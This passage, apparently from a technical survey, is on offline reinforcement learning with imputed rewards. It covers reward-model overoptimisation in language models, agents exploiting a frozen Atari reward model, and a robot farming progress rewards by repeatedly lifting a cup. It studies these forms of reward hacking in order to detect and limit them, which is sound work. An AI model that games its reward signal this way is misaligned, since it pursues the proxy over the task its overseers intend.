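Offline training doesn't run the policy, so a rising return curve is usually the value network's estimate of what the policy would earn. The estimate can rise because the policy has improved, because the filled-in rewards are too high, or because the value network is wrong. If the rewards include some for partial progress, a robot may also be able to raise its return without ever finishing the task.

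### The best of many wrong estimates

Training in effect compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest imputed return. Suppose every policy has a true return of 50, and errors in the reward model shift each imputed return up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. Each policy's imputed return is right on average, but the highest of them is, on average, above 50.

| Policies compared | Highest imputed return, on average | True return of the chosen policy |
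|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 50 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 69.3 | 50 |

A longer search looks like steady progress even when all the policies are equally good, because the highest estimated return tends to rise as more policies are compared. If the estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest of n estimates exceeds the true return by about σ√(2 ln n) on average when n is large. Real policies share many transitions and therefore many errors, so 10,000 of them may behave like a much smaller number.

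If the policies do differ, part of the apparent gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true values and errors are independent and normal. With errors that average zero, it is

expected true return = mean + (imputed return − mean) × V / (V + W)

where V is the variance of the true returns and W that of the errors. If both standard deviations are 5, half of any apparent gain is real. The best of 100 policies then has an imputed return of about 67.7 and a true return of about 58.9. Errors like these exaggerate progress but do not reverse it, because the expected true return still rises whenever the imputed one does.

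The imputed return can rise while the true return falls if the errors are larger for some policies than for others. In a hypothetical example, 100 policies stay near the labelled data and have true returns of 50 and errors of about 1, while another 100 leave it and have true returns of 40 and errors of about 10. The highest imputed return is 52.5 in the first group and 65.1 in the second. Training therefore picks a policy from the second group, which has an imputed return 12.6 higher than the best in the first group but a true return 10 lower.

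### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Human judgments were too expensive, so they treated a large reward model as the ground truth. It picked the better answer in each of many pairs, and they trained much smaller reward models on those choices. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

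They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The true gain followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the trained model's answers is from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The predicted score keeps rising past the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

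More labels and larger reward models led to higher true scores and a gentler decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes the same curve used for reinforcement learning and fits it to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

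Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the height of the peak depends on the number of labels, which is close to the question a lab with a fixed dataset faces. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all collected in advance and judged by a much larger model. They then used each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest true gain it reached at any number of answers.

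The peak rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a fit to √M. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, M grows 500-fold but √(ln M) grows by only about 40%. For the smallest model, ln M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Their explanation resembles the table of maxima above. Suppose each possible answer has its own independent reward with a standard deviation of σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The most that any method can gain is then

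σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence from the original policy and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so the bound stops rising once the divergence reaches 7.6. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 9.9. The assumption of independent rewards is severe, because it means that a label reveals nothing about similar answers. Still, networks that can generalise followed the predicted growth closely.

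Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the true reward. But someone who has only filled-in rewards sees a curve that keeps rising, and cannot tell where to stop.

### When the true return turns round

The true return does not always fall when a policy is trained on an imperfect reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on imperfect rewards in thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. The true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Their imperfect rewards were blends of the true reward and an unrelated random one, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often learned reward models fail, and the study is useful mainly for its explanation of the decline.

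The return is a linear function of the policy's occupancy, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible occupancies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the occupancy in the direction that raises the imputed return fastest. When the occupancy reaches a face, it has to change direction to stay inside the solid, and the new direction may lower the true return even though the old one raised it.

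An example with three actions shows this. An idle action gives a reward of 0, B gives 0.6, and C gives 0.5 but is labeled 0.9. The policy starts by choosing each action a third of the time.

| Stage | Idle | B | C | Imputed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Idle action abandoned | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

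At first the policy idles less, and both the imputed and the true return rise. Once it no longer idles, it can raise the imputed return only by replacing B with C, which lowers the true return. The early gains were real, but they were not evidence that later gains in the imputed return would also be real.

### A frozen reward model in Atari

The best-known demonstration is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine video games without giving them the score. Instead, the agents received rewards from a model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play, each clip less than two seconds long. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the real score. New comparisons were added during training, so they covered the agent's new behavior.

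Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model was still learning, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. It found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but the game did not, so the predicted return rose sharply while the game score collapsed. They found persistent failures of this kind only when the feedback had stopped.

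Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprint and explain the curves in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. While feedback continues, a person can penalize a loophole soon after the agent starts to use it, but nobody can do so after the reward model is frozen.

The reward model is normally frozen in offline learning, so the result is a reason for caution. But it probably overstates the danger for algorithms such as IQL, which use rewards only on recorded transitions and so can exploit only the errors that occur there. The Atari agent could produce any screen the game allows and search for one that the reward model scored too highly. The experiment is closer to model-based methods, which also use rewards on simulated steps. The published curves also show only one run per game.

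### Why a small average error is not enough

Even thorough testing of the reward model on held-out labels cannot, in general, rule all this out, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the reward is linear in d known features and fit it to n comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. The error of the fitted reward, averaged over the kinds of comparison in the data, shrinks in proportion to √(d/n).

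Yet they show that for every n above 1, there is a problem with only four actions in which the policy that relies on the fitted reward averages at least 0.1 less reward per decision than the best action.

The two results are compatible because an error's weight in the average depends on how often the action appears in the data, while its effect on the loss depends on how often the policy chooses that action. Suppose one action appears in a single comparison out of 10,000, and the model overestimates its reward by 0.7. That adds about 0.00005 to the average squared error, too little for a test to detect. But if a policy always chooses that action, its imputed return is too high by the full 0.7.

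A pessimistic method does succeed in the same four-action problem, with a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Like the original theory of Hu and colleagues, it uses the least favourable plausible weights, and the data need to cover only the best policy, not the bad ones.

Accuracy does not determine how fast the true reward rises either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy at ranking pairs of answers, a reward model with the first level can raise the true reward far more slowly than one with the second. A reward model can rank answers well but give nearly equal scores to those the policy currently produces, which leaves the policy little to learn from. In an offline experiment on 12 D4RL tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models that differed markedly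 in how well they predicted preferences, and found that the policies trained on them performed about equally well.

### When coverage makes a rise informative

A small average error becomes useful when the labels cover the places where the old and new policies differ. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the labelled data at each state and action, and let ε be the reward model's average absolute error under μ. Let D be the largest value of

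| d_π′(s, a) − d_π(s, a) | / μ(s, a)

where π is the old policy and π′ the new one. The identity for the difference between two policies then gives

| true change − imputed change | ≤ D ε / (1 − γ)

If the imputed return rises by more than the right-hand side, the true return has risen too.

In the earlier example with one decision, suppose half the labels are for A and half are for B, and the policy moves from choosing them equally often to always choosing B. D is then 0.5/0.5 = 1. If ε is 0.01, an imputed gain of 0.05 means a true gain between 0.04 and 0.06. If the new policy ever chooses C, which has no labels, D is infinite and no imputed gain, however large, can establish a true gain.

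Longer tasks need a bigger rise in return to show real progress. With γ = 0.99, D = 4 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 4 points on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. A policy whose return on the filled-in rewards rises by 15 points has certainly improved, but one whose return rises by 3 may not have.

To apply the bound, the lab has to measure ε on labels that were not used to train the reward model and that do not come from a biased selection of outcomes, like the one caused by the skipped questionnaires. It also needs the occupancies of both policies, which are hard to estimate from recordings. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the errors fall where they matter most and push in the same direction, so a rise below the threshold may still be real.

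### Rewards for progress

A robot that gets a reward only when it completes a task learns slowly, so researchers often add rewards along the way. Let Φ(s) be an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the task is complete in state s. The safe way to use it is the potential shaping described earlier, also called potential-based shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, use this method and credit it to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell.

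Over three steps, the discounted additions come to

[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ[ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + γ²[ γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state in between cancels, because it is added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next with the same discount. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final potential is zero, or the task goes on forever and γᵀ shrinks to zero, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which the robot's actions cannot change.

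The shaped return therefore equals the true return minus a constant, as long as all policies start from the same states. If the shaped return rises by 5, the true return also rises by 5. This holds for any Φ, however inaccurate, provided that each state gets the same number at the end of one step as at the start of the next. The terms no longer cancel if the reward model changes between the two calculations.

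Now suppose that a designer doesn't want to punish the robot for setbacks and rewards only forward progress:

max( Φ(s′) − Φ(s), 0 )

The robot lifts a cup, which raises Φ from 0.4 to 0.6, then lowers it, which returns Φ to 0.4, and lifts it again. Each lift earns 0.2 and lowering the cup earns 0, so 50 cycles earn 10 (ignoring discounting). Completing the task once, from Φ = 0 to Φ = 1, earns 1. The shaped return can therefore grow tenfold even though the robot stops completing the task. If decreases in Φ were subtracted, each cycle would earn 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

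Smaller mistakes have similar effects. If the designer leaves γ out of the formula but still discounts the return, a lift adds 0.2 to the return and lowering the cup one step later subtracts only 0.198. The robot gains 0.002 per cycle, or about 0.1 in total if it never stops. Using Φ itself as the reward is much worse. With γ = 0.99, a robot that waits for ever at Φ = 0.9 has a return of 90, whereas finishing the task would end the episode and stop the rewards.

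People can cause the same problem without writing a formula. In the Atari experiments, annotators sometimes preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that these judgments left agents stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

The guarantee requires the true task reward to be present, which is a problem for datasets with missing rewards. If the program receives only exact potential differences, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), and there is nothing to learn. If the designer keeps the potential of the last state, the program can learn, but only to reach final states that the reward model rates highly. A rising return then shows real progress only to the extent that those ratings are accurate.

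### Episodes that stop early

Many recordings end because time runs out before the robot finishes the task. Suppose the designer sets the potential to zero when the task is complete but leaves it unchanged when time runs out. Suppose also that completing the task earns a reward of 1, the robot starts at Φ = 0, and discounting is small enough to ignore.

| Policy | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
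| Finishes in 80% of attempts and otherwise gets nowhere | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always reaches Φ = 0.9 and never finishes | 0 | 0.9 |

Training that moves from the first policy to the second raises the shaped return by 0.1 but lowers the success rate from 80% to zero. The robot gets credit for reaching a promising position, whether or not it gets any further.

Nie and colleagues prevent this by setting the potential to zero at every ending, including time limits. They also exclude anything after the end of the episode from the value estimate, and the two choices have to agree. If a time limit is only where the recording stopped, a designer can instead keep both the last state's potential and its estimated value. Keeping only the potential gives the false credit in the table, while keeping only the value penalizes a robot for being far along when the recording ends.

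### Progress models that miss setbacks

Even when used correctly, a progress estimate can be misleading. Progress models are commonly trained on successful demonstrations, with elapsed time as the label, so a frame 60% of the way through gets 0.6. These labels only increase within a demonstration, so they contain no examples of lost progress. When a robot drops a cup, the model may predict that progress is still rising, which gives the action that caused the drop a positive reward. With potential-based shaping, such errors cancel over a whole episode and cannot change which policy is best, but they can still mislead the robot for much of its limited training time.

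Event2Reward, the method of Nie and colleagues, adds information about setbacks. The team drew on about 100,000 recordings of real robots and marked where progress stalled, went backwards or recovered. It is hard to say how much of a task is complete when a cup has fallen on the table, but easy to say that the robot is further from finishing than it was just before the fall. For a setback that the robot never makes good, the training loss is

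[ max( p_after − p_before + 0.1, 0 ) ]²

where the two p's are predicted progress after and before it. The loss is zero once the prediction falls by at least 0.1. Successful recordings without setbacks still get labels based on time, which keep the predictions spread over the range from 0 to 1.

Nie and colleagues tested the ingredients on four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. The table gives the average success rate during training and at the last test.

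| Rewards | During training | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| Success only, no shaping | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Time labels | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Time labels and preferences between whole attempts | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Setback comparisons only | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Time labels and setback comparisons | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Another control used the same mixture of recordings as the last row, but without the loss for setbacks. It averaged 19.1% during training, so the extra recordings alone do not explain the gain.

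The model in the row with preferences distinguished successful attempts from failed ones about 95% of the time, but the robot learned no faster. Knowing which attempt was better does not show when the worse one went wrong. The model trained only on setback comparisons ordered states correctly more often than the other models, but its predictions varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, so the shaping reward was almost zero.

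The combined model only partly fixes the problem. When the robot did not recover from a setback, the model gave lower progress after the setback than before it in only 54.5% of the held-out comparisons, up from 41.6% with time labels alone. This modest improvement was enough to nearly double average success during training.

In a larger test on 40 simulated tasks, Event2Reward averaged 62.5% success, compared with 44.4% without shaping. The progress model from *Robometer* did worse than no shaping on two of the four groups of tasks, although on one the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. On three tasks that required a real robot to insert a part precisely, the success rate after 30 minutes of training was 60.0% with Event2Reward, 37.8% with *Robometer* and 23.3% without shaping. The robots kept acting as they learned, so the team could measure success directly.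 A lab with only recordings would have had to judge the same reward models by the shaped return.

### Overestimated action values

The value network can also be wrong even when every reward is correct. The recursion for action values includes the term γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would choose next. If a′ is not in the data, its value is a guess, and the policy tends to choose the action with the highest guess. The table of maxima therefore applies at every step. Suppose each state has ten equally good actions, and the guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action with the highest guess is then overestimated by about 0.154 on average. With γ = 0.99, each earlier step carries over 99% of the accumulated error and adds its own, so the total approaches 0.154/0.01, or about 15 points.

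Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed the effect on Hopper with all the true rewards in place. They used DDPG, which was designed for agents that can act and has no safeguard against unrecorded actions. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time from identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did far worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from an expert. The learner soon preferred actions that the expert never took, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task.

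Fujimoto and colleagues name two causes besides missing data. In a random environment, a finite dataset may misrepresent where an action leads. Training also gives the most weight to situations that are common in the data, which may be rare under the new policy.

With filled-in rewards, value errors and label errors occur together, and a rising curve mixes them:

value estimate − true return = (value estimate − imputed return) + (imputed return − true return)

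The first bracket is the value network's error and the second is the reward model's. To separate them, a researcher with a simulator can run the learned policy from the usual starting states and add up the discounted rewards twice, once with the reward model's labels and once with the true rewards. With γ = 0.99 and a true reward of 0.2 for C, the earlier policy that chooses B 60% of the time and C 40% has an imputed return of 72 and a true return of 44. If the value network's estimate is 90, it exceeds the true return by 46 points, of which 18 come from the value network and 28 from the labels. Fujimoto and colleagues compared value estimates with measured returns in the same way, but their rewards were correct, so the whole gap was value error.

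A second check, on a benchmark, is to train the same algorithm on the same transitions with the true rewards. Any gap that remains between the value estimate and the return cannot come from the filled-in rewards.

The remedy depends on which error dominates. If the value network overrates unrecorded actions, more labels won't help. A stronger penalty on those actions can, but it won't correct inflated labels on recorded transitions. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for offline learning from preferences, is designed to limit the effect of overestimated rewards without separating the two errors. It labels the data with the average of several reward models and reduces the discount factor, γ, wherever the value estimates vary most. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 everywhere would reduce the cumulative effect of a constant per-step error from 100 times its size to 10 times. A lower γ also makes the policy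 give less weight to distant rewards, including real ones.

A hospital with no simulator can carry out only a small part of the test. It can train a value network to evaluate the doctors' own behaviour and compare the estimates with the total filled-in rewards in the recorded cases. A large gap would show that the value network is unreliable even for behaviour it was trained on, but a small gap would not show whether its estimates for a new policy are accurate or whether the filled-in rewards are right.

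## Does a good final policy show that the labels were right?

Researchers can find out whether a policy is good by measuring its true return in a simulator. But a good policy does not show that the labels were right, because offline algorithms can learn good policies from rewards that have nothing to do with the task.

### Constant rewards on D4RL

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked whether D4RL tasks need a reward at all before using them to test reward models. They trained four offline algorithms on three versions of each dataset: one with the true rewards, one with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and one with every reward set to zero. One of the algorithms was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with better results than usual. The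 table gives AWR's true returns, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | True rewards | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Maze2D, small | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze2D, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

(Returns are comparable only within a row.)

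On the medium data for HalfCheetah and Hopper, AWR did almost as well without the true rewards as with them. In the mazes, AWR without the true rewards did little better than random actions, and sometimes worse.

The formula for AWR's weights explains most of this:

weight = exp( [ return that followed the action − expected return ] / β )

where β is a constant. If every reward is zero, both returns are zero and every action gets a weight of 1, which is plain imitation. Imitating a fairly good runner produces a fairly good runner. Imitating a ball that travels to one random goal after another does not produce a ball that goes to the right one.

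A constant label other than zero can help more than zeros do. Hopper's average reward is positive, so when every step is labelled with that average, an action followed by 300 more steps gets a higher return than one followed by 100. AWR then favours actions that keep the robot upright, even though the labels are the same whether or not it falls. On Hopper's random data, this was enough to match the performance of a policy trained on the true rewards, and the constant outperformed zeros on all five Hopper datasets.

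Shin and colleagues conclude that expert data need no reward function. Their results for BEAR, an algorithm that keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones, support this. On HalfCheetah's expert data, BEAR scored 11,329 with the true rewards, 11,269 with every reward replaced by the average and 10,628 with zeros. Their results for AWR on the same data don't support the conclusion, because its three scores were similar only because it failed every time. AWR scored 468, 511 and 493, about an eighth of what it scored on the medium data.

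How much wrong rewards hurt the final policy also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, replacing the true rewards with their average lowered AWR's return from 4,138 to 3,935 but CQL's from 5,603 to 1,145.

### Why pessimism can find the goal

Imitation cannot explain policies that do much better than the recorded behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues trained many such policies on three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

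Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world. The true reward is 1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings that touch lava stop early, and the others run until a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. They trained pessimistic value iteration on each of the three wrong rewards. It learned the same policy every time, and that policy reached the key, which plain imitation failed to do.

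A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm plans for 20 steps, recordings in which the agent misses the key last at most 10 steps, and the agent gets the key or lava reward only once. The algorithm has no data on what follows the end of a recording, so it counts each missing step as −1, the worst case.

| Recorded path | Missing steps | True rewards | Zero | Random, on average | Reversed |
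|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches lava at step 3 | 17 | −18 | −17 | −15.5 | −16 |
| Wanders until the time limit | 10 | −10 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| Reaches the key and stays | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | −1 |

The key comes first in every column. With reversed rewards, the agent gains 1 by touching lava but loses the 17 it would have earned in the steps that are missing afterwards, so the differences in episode length outweigh the labels.

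The theorem generalises this. Many pessimistic algorithms do nearly as well as possible under a set of rewards that match the labels on the data, including one that severely penalises everything outside the data. Such an algorithm therefore in effect maximises the labelled return under the constraint that it never leaves the data.

Suppose the data cover the best policy, and every near-solution to the constrained problem has a nearly optimal true return. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then learns a nearly optimal policy even from wrong labels, and that this policy rarely leaves the data. The policy's shortfall from optimal shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

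The second assumption does most of the work. Li and colleagues call it positive data bias, and measure it as 1/ε, where ε is the largest true shortfall among those near-solutions. If all the data come from the best policy, staying within them means copying it, so ε is zero and the bias is infinite. For practical use they propose an estimate:

data bias ≈ J* / max( J* − lowest return with wrong rewards, 0 )

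where J* is an estimate of the best possible return. The result is 1 if some wrong reward leads to a return of zero, and 2 if the worst of them still leads to half the best return.

### Scores with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, including IQL, CQL and two provably pessimistic methods, one of which is ATAC. The table shows ATAC's scores on some of the D4RL datasets. The last column shows the result of the formula with 100 as the best score.

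| Dataset | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed | Data bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 11.8 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 3.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 1.7 |

In Hopper's medium data, an episode ends when the robot falls, and the episode's score is almost proportional to its length. All three wrong rewards led to better policies on this data than the true reward did. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length is unrelated to their quality. ATAC with wrong rewards did worse than imitation on the medium-expert data.

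The effect also appeared on some of the 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. For inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with zeros and 92% with reversed rewards, compared with 58% for imitation. But for opening a drawer, zeros lowered its success rate from 72% to 35%. The bias in these datasets comes partly from a change that Li and colleagues made. They ended each episode at success and marked that ending as final, so the algorithm treats a successful episode as lasting forever. In the original version, every episode lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias.

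Some of the D4RL comparisons change both the rewards and the data. Li and colleagues edited the wrong-reward datasets to remove the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d falls, because otherwise falling would count as a way to stay within the data. The main true-reward runs kept those transitions. On Hopper's random data, ATAC scored 5.6 with true rewards and 22.6 with all rewards set to zero. Most of that gain came from removing the falls, since ATAC scored 18.8 with true rewards when the falls were removed.

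The same check on CQL shows that a bad final policy doesn't prove the labels were wrong. On Walker2d's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with all rewards set to zero, but it also scored only 2.1 with true rewards after the falls were removed.

Li and colleagues also used the true score to tune each algorithm's degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward. Their scores show what pessimistic algorithms can achieve with wrong labels, but a lab without the true reward cannot tune them this way and should expect lower scores.

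### The price of varied data

The theorem implies that wider coverage makes a better policy learnable but also makes the result more sensitive to the labels. Suppose a dataset contains only action B from the earlier example, which gives a reward of 0.6. A policy that stays within the data earns 0.6 whatever the labels are. Now add recordings of action C, with a true reward of 0.8, and of an idle action with a reward of 0. Correct labels raise the return to 0.8, but wrong labels can lower it to 0.

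Hopper follows this pattern. The medium-replay data are more varied than the medium data because many policies produced them. ATAC scored higher on the medium-replay data with true rewards (101.5 against 84.8), but much lower on them with reversed rewards (48.1 against 91.5). Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt when no good reward is available, contrary to the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible.

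Reward imputation faces this trade-off. The more varied the unlabelled recordings are, the more the final policy depends on the filled-in rewards. It depends very little on them when all the unlabelled recordings come from an expert, as in some of the zero-label experiments by Yu and colleagues.

### Tasks that need the right reward

Researchers who want to compare reward models need datasets on which training with wrong rewards produces a poor policy. Shin and colleagues selected five D4RL tasks, including both mazes, where uninformative rewards made the policy clearly worse. They then tested their own method, offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), on these tasks. OPRL selects the pairs of recorded clips on which seven reward networks disagree most, has a person choose the better clip in each pair, and trains the networks on those choices. The trained networks then label the dataset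 with rewards for an offline algorithm.

The scores below are scaled so that random actions score 0 and training with the true rewards scores 100. With at most 15 comparisons, which a program made using the true return, OPRL scored 93.5 in the small maze and 86.4 in the medium one. The better of the two uninformative rewards scores about 13 in the small maze and −11 in the medium one, so the learned rewards made a large difference. On Hopper's medium data, OPRL scored 93.6, but a constant reward scores about 104, so this result does not support the reward model.

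Shin and colleagues also designed tasks whose full solutions never appear in the data. In one maze, after 25 comparisons, the policy learned to reach its goal by a longer route that avoids a forbidden region. In an open maze, the data contained only trips between random points, but the policy learned from a person's preferences to patrol in anticlockwise circles.

The data for a third set of tasks came from 1,000 random attempts, each 200 steps long, at moving a cart with a pole hinged to it.

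| Desired behaviour | Steps in the recordings | Steps with OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole upright | 23 | 111 |
| Spin it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spin it anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The two spinning policies learned opposite behaviours from the same recordings. A tendency to stay within the data would have pushed both policies in the same direction, so the difference must have come from the labels.

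Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reward Learning*, built a larger benchmark around the same concern. For each of eight Meta-World tasks, they saved a policy's training experience up to the point where about half of its attempts succeeded. They then ran IQL on the true rewards and on the three wrong ones that Li and colleagues had used. Success rates were between 56% and 100% with the true rewards, and between 0.2% and 26% with all-zero rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses these datasets for this reason, citing the survival instinct.

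### Crediting the reward model with the difference

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to separate what it gains by maximising the reward from what it gains by staying within the data. The same control works for reward models. Train the algorithm on deliberately wrong labels, keep everything else the same, and credit the reward model only with the difference:

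share recovered = (score with learned labels − score with wrong labels) / (score with true rewards − score with wrong labels)

In one of Choi and colleagues' datasets, a robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole. Training with true rewards led to a success rate of 78.8%, and training with every reward set to zero led to 24.7%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on 500 comparisons, led to 24.8%. That is almost a third of the success rate with true rewards, but only 0.1 percentage points of the 54.1-point gap between zero and true rewards.

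Choi and colleagues' own method, LiRE, did better, reaching 49.1% with 500 comparisons, which is 45% of the possible gain over zeros. LiRE places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with clips already there, then derives many more comparisons from the finished list. It also replaces the usual exponential preference formula with the ratio R(τ₁) / [R(τ₁) + R(τ₂)].

| Task | True rewards | Zero | Ordinary model | Share recovered | LiRE | Share recovered |
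|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep into hole | 78.8% | 24.7% | 24.8% | 0% | 49.1% | 45% |
| Press button | 88.3% | 12.1% | 9.6% | −3% | 67.2% | 72% |
| Pull lever | 98.5% | 1.3% | 50.5% | 51% | 95.7% | 97% |
| Open drawer | 100% | 25.7% | 98.1% | 97% | 99.4% | 99% |

On the sweeping task, the ordinary model reached 49.7% when Choi and colleagues gave it the ratio formula, so LiRE's gain came from the formula and not from the ranked lists. With the usual formula, the ordinary model reached 36.0% after 5,000 passes over the comparisons instead of 300, so its failure was partly due to too little training.

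The choice of wrong label affects the answer. Zeros and random numbers contain no information about the task, whereas reversed rewards contain misleading information. Reversed rewards led to a success rate of 0.07% for sweeping, and the ordinary model beats that by almost 25 points although it adds nothing to the zeros. The fair baseline is the best score among the uninformative labels. (The estimate of data bias uses the lowest score because its purpose is to find out how much damage wrong labels can do.)

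The formula doesn't work when training on true rewards scores no better than training on wrong ones, because there is then no gain to take a share of. Learned rewards can also do better than true ones, as they did in some of the PDS experiments. When Choi and colleagues put a wall in front of the button, LiRE reached 79.1%, compared with 56.3% for the true rewards. A share of 100% or more shows that the labels were useful for training on that dataset, but they may still be inaccurate.

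In the 1% experiment by Romeo and Bagdanov, IQL averaged 48.8 with predicted rewards. Li and colleagues got the same IQL average over the same nine datasets with every reward set to zero. The match is partly luck, since Li and colleagues used different code, tuned each run on the true score and removed the falls. Still, it suggests that the predicted rewards gave IQL little or nothing beyond what the recordings alone provided. Li and colleagues did not test TD3+BC, so their results allow no similar comparison for it.

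Comparing a policy only with one trained on true rewards can mislead. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, policies trained on learned rewards performed about as well as those trained on true rewards, or slightly worse, over 12 D4RL tasks, even though some of the reward models predicted preferences better than others. This is possibly because some of these datasets leave little room for a better reward model to improve the policy. Matching the score of a policy trained on true rewards is evidence for a reward model only on datasets where policies trained on uninformative labels score much lower.

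A hospital cannot compute the share recovered, because it cannot measure the true return. But it can train one policy on the reward model's labels and another on zeros or shuffled labels, then compare the treatments they recommend. If the recommendations are nearly the same, the reward model had little influence on the policy, and evidence that the policy is good is only weak evidence that the labels are right. If the recommendations differ, the labels mattered, but the comparison does not show which policy is better.

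### When the data favour the wrong behaviour

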